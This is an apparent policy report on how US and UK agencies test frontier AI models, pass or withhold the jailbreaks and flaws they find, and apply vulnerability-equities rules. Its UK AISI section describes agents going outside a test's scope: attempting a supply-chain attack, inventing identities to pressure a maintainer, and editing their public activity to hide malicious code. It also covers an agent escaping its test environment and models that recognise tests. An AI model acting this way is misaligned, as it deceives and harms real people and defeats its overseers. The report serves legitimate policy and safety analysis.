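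The testers could instead take the version meant for the public, with its safeguards on, and try to make it help with an attack. If they succeed, they have found a jailbreak, which only the developer can properly repair. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 this way. Section 3 does not mention safeguards or jailbreaks.

Or they could have the model search a web browser's code for security holes. Any hole it found would be a flaw in the browser, and the browser's maker would have to fix it. The AI developer might not be involved in the repair.

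The same 30 days of access could serve all three purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the review period will give agencies time to probe models for offensive and defensive uses, and says it might reveal "potential abuse pathways" earlier. Companies that take part may also face more searching questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. So the NSA could well learn of jailbreaks through a programme set up to measure hacking ability, and the order has no rule for handling them.

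### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the order deals with flaws in other software. It directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check that reported ones are real, and help develop and distribute patches.

The White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. It pools findings from government and industry and ranks them by importance, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that identifies duplicate reports and supports validation, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Duplicates are a problem when many people use similar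 models to search the same open-source code, because its volunteer maintainers may receive the same report many times.

Critics mostly doubt that finding and sorting flaws is the hard part. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that analysts were asking whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order companies to make them. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

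At the launch, the administration also had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect the data. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that a large federal store of sensitive information could attract attackers. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the government's AI testing rules, stated that Gold Eagle relied on legal protections that would lapse on September 30 unless Congress extended them.

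Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities, so it is not a channel for jailbreaks. It might accept a report of an ordinary security hole in an AI product, like the ones CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A jailbreak like the one Amazon's researchers reported would not obviously belong there, even though officials were building the clearinghouse during the dispute over that jailbreak.

The NSA could also learn of many software flaws through Gold Eagle before the software's makers have fixed them. Section 2(d) does not forbid the agency from exploiting those flaws in the meantime.

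### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. The official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what it would measure (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

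The White House went over the framework with companies the next day, and some of its contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national-security risk. People briefed at the meetings said the text did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national-security risk". The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

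The NSA can still test open models despite that exclusion, because it can download them without making an agreement or telling the developer. No confidentiality terms would apply, and the developer would not be expecting a report. The NSA could therefore collect flaws in Chinese models, many of which are open, without using the framework.

The White House decided not to publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, leaving American allies and everyone else without them. Even the companies may not have a copy. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had seen a draft and sent back changes, but by September 9 were essentially relying on memory. A company without a copy would find it hard to point to a clause that entitles it to a test result.

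The same article reported that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. The omission was notable because an OpenAI agent had recently escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely redacted and learned little except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

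The Office of the National Cyber Director then refused to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026) reported in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the office withheld all 30 records it had identified, citing national security.

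The government has good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, because companies could train on them and foreign hackers could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. The argument for secrecy is weaker for the administrative rules, because the government could publish how soon a developer is told about a flaw, and who may delay the report, without revealing the questions.

### The memorandum that replaced Biden's

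Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, along with the associated guidance.

The old memorandum, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), contained the clearest published instructions on passing test results to developers. It required the institute that became CAISI to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The institute also had to tell the developers, before release, what risks it had found and how to reduce them.

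The memorandum also required any agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI to send the results within 30 days to the institute, the civilian body that dealt with developers. The institute would therefore normally have received the NSA's findings.

The rules required agencies to share results in ways "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information", which left a large exception. The NSA could have used it to withhold details, though an official who wanted to keep a result from the institute would still have needed a reason.

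The public text of the new memorandum contains no equivalent of these instructions. They may survive in some form in a classified annex, which was due by early September, or in agreements between agencies. CAISI still has its own agreements with five developers, and the loss of the 2024 memorandum does not prevent it from reporting what its own staff find.

Biden called for classified testing by the NSA before Trump did. He gave the agency 120 days to develop a way to test models' hacking abilities quickly, "in coordination with" the institute. The 2026 documents gave the NSA more authority and removed the published duty to send results to the civilian testers.

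The new memorandum does give companies other ways to learn about flaws. It directed the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies by early October, mainly to protect frontier AI from theft and attack. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and running joint red-team exercises. A flaw found in a joint exercise would be hard to keep secret from the company, because its staff would probably see it at the same time as the NSA's.

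Another provision could complicate repairs. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or "materially modify" an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. A developer usually fixes a jailbreak by changing the model or its filters. If the military used the same system, the developer might have to get the government's permission first, and officials could refuse a repair that made the model less useful for military hacking. The provision probably wouldn't affect a separate public version of the model.

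### What is left for CAISI

The reported halt to CAISI's publications came about a week after the order. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) said the halt had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models, and suggested that CAISI was losing ground to the security agencies.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI to keep a meaningful role in future reviews because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. Events that month partly supported this expectation. After the dispute over Fable 5, the government still relied on CAISI's researchers to test Anthropic's old and new safeguards.

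The most likely division of labour is that the NSA measures hacking ability in secret, while CAISI leads the unclassified testing and tells developers about the jailbreaks it finds. This is an inference from the published documents, since the framework itself is secret. The Congressional Research Service also found the organisations' roles unclear. If the inference is right, how likely a developer is to hear about a jailbreak may depend on which agency finds it.

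### The September accord and the auditors

The White House accord of September 29 offers another way to find flaws, because the companies that signed it agreed to work with external auditors, though they set no dates at the time. On December 3, the White House published deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had accepted. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of the year. Each is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January.

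Because the companies hire the auditors, the companies will presumably receive the findings first, whereas in NSA testing the government learns the result before the developer does. A company's auditor also has no obvious reason to keep a jailbreak secret for use in spying. But an auditor who depends on the company for payment may be reluctant to press it about a serious flaw, and the published commitments set no deadline for finishing an audit.

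The companies agreed on the deadlines with a White House task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. None of the published commitments requires a company to send audit findings to the task force. If companies do start reporting flaws to it, the reports will go to the country's top intelligence official, whereas reports to CAISI go to a civilian standards agency.

### The argument over the NSA's role

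The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected to how much the order leaves to one agency. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Nobody outside the NSA has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. A poor benchmark might miss a dangerous model or label a harmless one dangerous.

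Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts, already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and do not take money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. The order sets no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", so Liu also wanted NIST to publish some.

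The proposal would probably make the benchmark more accurate but would cause some delay. It would do less to reduce secrecy. The research centres get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the agency they were checking. They would also have no power to tell a developer about a flaw. Requiring assessors to send each confirmed safeguard flaw to the developer would fix that, and the requirement could be added to the same arrangement.

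The case for involving the NSA is still strong. Senator Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, also called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise world-class and critical for judging leading models. His letter mentioned foreign theft of AI technology and attempts by hostile states to hijack models or corrupt their training data, and tracking such states is part of the NSA's job.

The NSA also has knowledge that civilian testers lack. To judge whether a model gives attackers something new, a tester has to know what attackers can already do, and governments keep much of that information secret. Without it, CAISI might be alarmed by a technique that foreign hackers have used for years, or overlook one that only the best have mastered. Budd's solution was to let the two bodies work together. That would be sensible if CAISI could also tell developers what the joint work found, but the order leaves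 that to officials' discretion.

### How a secret tester can give a developer something usable

Developers can still learn from classified testing. The best public example is a project on nuclear weapons that predates the 2026 order. Anthropic, the source of this account, ran it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the American nuclear arsenal.

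NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is classified, so they wrote a list of warning signs to share with Anthropic's staff instead of handing over everything they had learned. The list separates worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and NNSA staff chose a classification level for it that allowed them to share it.

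Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. It could not check the classifier on real conversations without exposing its users' data to the government, so it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic made changes and the two sides repeated the process.

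In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons-related prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas almost all conversations in real traffic are harmless. Because the test used only hundreds of prompts, it could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of around 1%, which would flag many innocent people in real traffic.

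The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. It flagged people discussing news about the Middle East, but a second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were trying dangerous prompts and didn't know it was running.

Anthropic got something it could build into its product without the NNSA having to publish its secrets. The company planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could benefit from the year of secret testing.

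The NSA could do something similar with hacking. It could keep its benchmark secret but give developers a list of the kinds of request that most need blocking. This would work less well for jailbreaks, because a developer usually needs the actual input, or something close to it, to fix one. But the input need not be secret even if the answer it produced is, so a tester could often send the developer the jailbreak with a harmless request in place of the classified one.

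The NNSA and the NSA differ more in their motives than in their methods. The NNSA gains nothing if a chatbot helps strangers design a bomb, so it had good reason to help Anthropic prevent that. Besides testing models, the NSA breaks into foreign systems, and a flaw in a model that a foreign government uses could help it do so.

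## The UK institute in 2026: an incident reported to developers and a US request to test first

In July 2026, while the US government was moving much of its testing towards the NSA, UK AISI found that models in one of its tests had been attacking real people and organisations. It told OpenAI six days later and published an account the next day. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Britain lost early access to at least one model before the US government reportedly dropped the request.

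### The July incident

On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code for a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit software. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute stopped the related tests, cut internal access to the most capable models and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of the alert.

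The response was quick, but the activity had begun on July 25, so agents had been misusing the live internet for up to three days before anyone noticed.

UK AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

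Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 combined runs. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

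That agent tried to slip malicious code into software that other people use, a technique called a supply-chain attack. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer of the project to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

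The testers' choices made this possible. They gave the agents internet access so the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were common practice. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude it could not finish the task without going outside its intended scope.

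The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. They did not explain how the agents could use the internet and did not forbid deceiving people. UK AISI had thought such warnings unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

The faulty instructions explain only part of the incident, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. A competent human tester also wouldn't assume they were allowed to invent people to trick a stranger just because nobody had ruled it out. So the incident is evidence of both a flaw in the models and weak controls at the institute.

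### What the developers learned, and when

OpenAI (2026) wrote that UK AISI told it about the incident on August 3. The institute published its report on August 4, and OpenAI published its own account the same day.

It is not clear when Anthropic learned of the incident. On August 4 the company said it looked forward to working with UK AISI "to learn more about this incident", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That suggests Anthropic did not yet have the full details.

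Six days is slow compared with CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said came immediately. Some of the delay was reasonable, because UK AISI had to review all 122 runs to learn which models had done what. However, an early warning to both companies could have helped other organisations testing the same models. The risk was real, as the private testing firm Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI later said it would review its arrangements with outside testers, including how they notify it of incidents.

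OpenAI said that its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reused a login credential that another company's agent had left in public, and had exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI knew of no evidence that any outside system had contacted it.

Anthropic took longer to publish its findings. On August 31, it acknowledged the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said it was carrying out an in-depth analysis.

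Before publishing, UK AISI also told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. It planned an independent review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its past tests for similar behaviour.

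The institute was unusually open about a failure that was partly its own. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks* noted that on the day the institute published its account, the White House was showing companies its own unpublished testing framework.

This is the best-documented case of a government body passing on evidence that a model had acted against its developer's intent. Unlike in the ChatGPT Agent case, the testers themselves published the number of runs, the dates and their own mistakes, and the companies' accounts agree with theirs.

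The case is less useful for predicting whether a government would disclose a flaw it wanted to keep secret. The agents had left traces on a public website, and a member of the public had already examined the suspicious code, so UK AISI could not have kept the incident secret for long. It also had little to gain from secrecy, because a model's tendency to overstep its instructions doesn't give a spy access to anyone's accounts.

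### The October follow-ups

In August, UK AISI could not tell whether the agents had understood that their targets were real. It published a further investigation on October 23, and Anthropic published a separate one the same day.

In the institute's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

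AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This weakens the most innocent explanation for the attacks, that the model thought it was playing a game, because correcting that belief should have reduced them. The finding isn't conclusive, because the replays were themselves simulations and the model may not have believed what it was told.

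Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst. They recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a poor excuse from the model could make almost any bad result look harmless.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the transcripts of the most serious Mythos 5 run and the other eight. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe. Anthropic's agreement makes the findings more credible, since it had a commercial reason to blame the test.

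The company had responded very differently in June, when US officials acted on a jailbreak they had described to it only by phone. In the British case, the company could read full transcripts of what the model had done. Such transcripts probably make it easier for a tester and a developer to agree, though the facts of the July incident were also much harder to dispute.

Disclosure did not lead to a quick fix. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at recognising a test.

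Before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI ran the model in a new test it had built, in which a language model simulates the whole environment, so nothing an agent does can reach the outside world. OpenAI released Astra about a month after it heard about the July incident, which left little time to change how it trained the model.

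The new test shows how a flaw found in one model can help testers examine the next. UK AISI discovered the July behaviour by accident while testing hacking ability, and within two months it had a safe way to test for it. But UK AISI can only run such a test before a model's release if the developer gives it early access.

### The White House's request to test first

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

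A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so the request is fairly well established, but its exact terms are not public. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to allies (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, in the London newspaper City AM). This is a reasonable aim if a new model can find unrepaired security holes. But testing by a few specialists in London is much less risky than a public release, and it is unclear from this explanation why the two governments could not test at the same time.

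The official also said testing first was "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was either recent or little known, because the UK and US institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024.

The July incident could have given officials another reason to worry about sending models to London. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reported the request in the context of a series of recent AI incidents. But the official's explanation to Politico was about American security, and no public evidence connects the request to UK AISI's mistakes.

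The companies' arrangements with UK AISI are voluntary, and the White House's request apparently was too. But in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, so neither company would have wanted to risk refusing the request.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before launch. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, who directs UK AISI, acknowledged in September that the institute had not received the model. He also said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

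Mythos 5.1 is the only confirmed case of UK AISI losing early access to a model. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but it is not clear whether the institute tested any of the three before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that the institute would not get access to test the companies' new models, while Politico reported only a wait for US testing.

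On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, said American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The article also said that Trump's AI task force had announced two days earlier that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

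Citing the Telegraph, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The article also listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again, although the September reports had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

UK AISI has since continued to work with OpenAI. On December 1, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into the network. Successful attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

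The testers needed OpenAI's help to switch off its hacking safeguards, so the two were still working together after September. But a report published in December doesn't show when OpenAI handed over GPT-6.2 Astra, so it doesn't confirm that early access was fully back to normal.

### Why late access means fewer flaws to share

A tester who finds a jailbreak two weeks before launch gives the developer a chance to fix it or postpone the launch before any criminal can use the model. If the tester gets the model on launch day and finds the same jailbreak two weeks later, the public has been exposed for those two weeks, and someone else may already have found it.

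Repairs and retests can take months, as they did for OpenAI's biological safeguards, so early access may be too short even if British testers don't have to wait. If US agencies test for several weeks first and the developer keeps its launch date, British testers may have time for one quick round or none.

Starting tests late matters most for misaligned behaviour. A developer can add a filter after launch, but it may have to retrain a model to change how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. The July behaviour also appeared in a minority of runs, so a tester with time for only a few runs could easily have missed it.

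Mythos 5.1 is a particularly unfortunate example because its predecessor was responsible for most of the July incident, and UK AISI, the institute that knew most about that incident, could not check the new model before launch. Anthropic initially limited the model to American organisations, so UK AISI could not sign up for it afterwards as an ordinary customer either.

American testing could make up for part of the loss. But CAISI is much smaller than the UK institute, and different teams try different jailbreaks, as the two institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. With one team gone, some flaws would probably not be found until after release.

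Testing first would also have made it easier for the US to keep a flaw secret, at least for a few weeks. When two governments test a model at the same time, neither can count on keeping a flaw to itself, because the other may find it and tell the developer. A government that always tests first may for a time be the only one that knows about a flaw. No public evidence suggests that the White House wanted this, and its stated reason was defensive.

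### Ties to British intelligence and defence

UK AISI has had ties to the security agencies from the start. It grew out of a government taskforce whose advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. In November 2024, the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research to study how AI affects national security. The laboratory's partners include the institute, GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), several universities and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

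The connection became more prominent in February 2025, when the institute took its present name. The government said the institute would work with the defence laboratory to assess the risks of frontier AI and run a team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. These public descriptions are about understanding threats and defending against them, and none mentions using model flaws against anyone.

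The NCSC is the institute's most visible partner. The NCSC and UK AISI together wrote the 2025 advice on handling jailbreak reports, and the institute's report on the July incident directed organisations to the NCSC's guidance and free warning service. The intelligence agencies also have reason to follow the institute's work. Butcher mentioned reports that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had warned ministers about hostile states and terrorists using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure.

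Much less is public about who in government sees a particular finding. There appears to be no public list of the agencies that receive UK AISI's unpublished research, and no published rule on whether an agency can see a flaw before the developer does. The US is slightly more open, since NIST has named the agencies in its testing taskforce.

In its July report, AISI wrote that it had notified GitHub and other affected parties, but it did not say whether it had told GCHQ or the NCSC. Someone very likely told the NCSC, which helps handle serious cyber incidents in Britain. That would be ordinary defensive work, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also spies.

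GCHQ has also shared intelligence closely with the NSA for decades, so the two countries' testers are less independent of each other than they appear. A jailbreak found in London could reach the NSA through GCHQ, and one found in Maryland could reach GCHQ through the NSA, without either country telling the developer.

UK AISI depends on the developers' trust, which makes secrecy less likely. To keep a flaw secret, GCHQ would have to persuade the institute not to tell engineers it sometimes meets weekly. GCHQ has an equities process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, but designed it for ordinary software.

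## How the US and UK decide whether to keep software flaws, and whether the rules cover AI models

Under their equities processes, the American and British governments both start from the position that they should tell a product's maker about a flaw. They can still keep the flaw secret if officials decide its value for spying or other operations outweighs the danger to everyone who relies on the product. Both governments wrote the rules with ordinary software in mind, and neither appears to have said publicly whether the rules cover AI models.

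Under the published US rules, security holes like the ones in ChatGPT Agent almost certainly qualify for review. A jailbreak probably does too, although an agency that wanted to avoid the review could point to an exclusion. Evidence that a model is misaligned probably doesn't qualify. The British wording is looser, but GCHQ runs the process, and nothing published requires UK AISI to use it.

### The American process

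The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) dates from 2010. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, contains its current public rules. Agencies are supposed to disclose flaws unless they can show an overriding interest in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

A flaw qualifies for review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known if the product's maker already knows about it, even if nobody else does.

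An agency that learns of a flaw sends a description to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat, and recommends disclosing or retaining the flaw. The NSA has one business day to alert the other agencies. Any agency with a stake in the decision then has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, they have seven more business days to settle the matter before it goes to the Equities Review Board.

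Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State, the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA participates as part of the Defense Department. If members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the White House.

As secretariat, the NSA gets no extra vote, but it sees the flaws other agencies submit. A civilian agency that submitted a jailbreak would be giving it to an intelligence agency before anyone had decided whether to tell the developer.

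The board weighs four groups of interests:

- defence, meaning how much harm the flaw could do and how easily the maker could fix it
- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations
- the government's relations with industry
- its relations with other countries

The board can also choose something between full disclosure and silence, such as telling people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, restricting how agencies use it, warning allied governments in secret, or informing the maker indirectly. If the board keeps a flaw, it must review the decision every year.

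The charter exempts flaws from the board's review if they are subject to agreements with partners, such as allied governments, or tied to sensitive operations. A classified annex contains the details. Agencies must report exempt flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many there are.

The charter also lists weaknesses that don't count as vulnerabilities, including poor configuration, products designed without security features, and misuse of a device's available features. The last exclusion matters a good deal for jailbreaks.

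### The British process

GCHQ published its process in November 2018, about a year after the American charter. Ian Levy, then technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the default as "to tell the vendor and have them fix it", according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. He added that GCHQ sometimes keeps a flaw secret and uses it to build intelligence capabilities.

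The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog that inspects the process, described three panels in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. A technical panel of specialists from the intelligence agencies considers the flaw. An Equity Board, usually chaired by a senior NCSC official, then brings in other departments as needed. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process is working and considers cases the board refers to it. In exceptional cases, the chief executive can refer a decision to the director of GCHQ and then to the foreign secretary.

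Officials consider whether the danger can be reduced, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, and what risk Britain and its allies would run if GCHQ kept it. They review every decision within 12 months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. IPCO's *The Equities Process* says that keeping a flaw requires "a clear and overriding national security benefit".

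At least two kinds of flaw skip this review. SecurityWeek reported that each country's process exempts flaws that the other country has shared. According to Townsend, the NCSC also exempts flaws that outsiders report to it, and passes them on to the maker. A researcher who reported a jailbreak to the NCSC could therefore expect it to reach the developer, if the NCSC treated the jailbreak as a vulnerability.

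SecurityWeek thought the biggest difference between the countries was that the NSA holds the central role in the United States, while in Britain it belongs to the NCSC, whose main job is defence. This probably tilts Britain slightly towards disclosure. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that nearly all the decision-makers come from the intelligence community.

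Britain has an outside inspector, IPCO, which visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and sat in on a board meeting. SecurityWeek had doubted that IPCO could play any active part, because the law forbids it to jeopardise intelligence operations. IPCO found that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned how far GCHQ was adding up the risk from all the flaws it had kept, which can be large even when each flaw poses a small risk, particularly if somebody steals the whole collection.

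The inspections have had a legal basis since December 2022. They are one of several duties the watchdog has taken on since 2017 without extra money, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), and its budget for 2025–26 was about 4% lower than the year before.

### How many flaws the governments disclose

The latest official US figure appears to be for the 2023 financial year, when the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, 29 of these were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the government had reconsidered. So the government sometimes discloses a flaw it had decided to keep, although the software's maker may wait years to hear about it.

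ODNI doesn't know how many of the 39 flaws have been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. This is a strange gap, since the purpose of disclosing flaws is to get them patched.

The public also doesn't know how many flaws the government kept, so the 39 it disclosed could be nearly all of the flaws or a small fraction of them. Congress gets a classified version of the report, which must also include the number of flaws that agencies submitted and the number they excluded from review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

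Britain has published even less. The only official count that seems to be public is from 2016, when GCHQ said it had disclosed more than 20 flaws so far that year (Security Affairs, *The British GCHQ has disclosed dozens vulnerabilities this year*, 2016). The flaws included a serious one in the Firefox browser and two in the iPhone's operating system.

### EternalBlue

The best-known case of a retained flaw causing harm involves EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Weaver, 2019), the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw once it was clear that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool the next month.

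In May, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million. A second outbreak, NotPetya, used the same tool.

The patch was two months old when WannaCry struck, but many organisations had not installed it. Slow patching is less of a problem for a model that runs on its developer's servers. But a similar theft could easily happen, because a jailbreak may be only a page of text, which is easier to copy and use than a hacking tool.

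### Which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities

The charter defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information.

The two security holes in ChatGPT Agent clearly fit, since they could have exposed private accounts to a stranger. Agent hijacking fits nearly as well, because developers train agents to ignore instructions from strangers and a successful hijacking defeats that protection. An agency could still argue that a hijacked agent is only doing what its maker designed it to do, which is to read text and follow instructions.

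Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has used the ordinary chat box to get an answer that the developer meant to block, without stealing anyone's data or breaking the service. An official could call this misuse of an available feature, which the charter excludes.

That reading is possible but not very convincing. The exclusion refers to the features of a "device", which suggests its drafters were thinking of things like industrial equipment. Also, a safeguard exists to control what users can do, and bypassing a security control is a normal example of exploiting a vulnerability.

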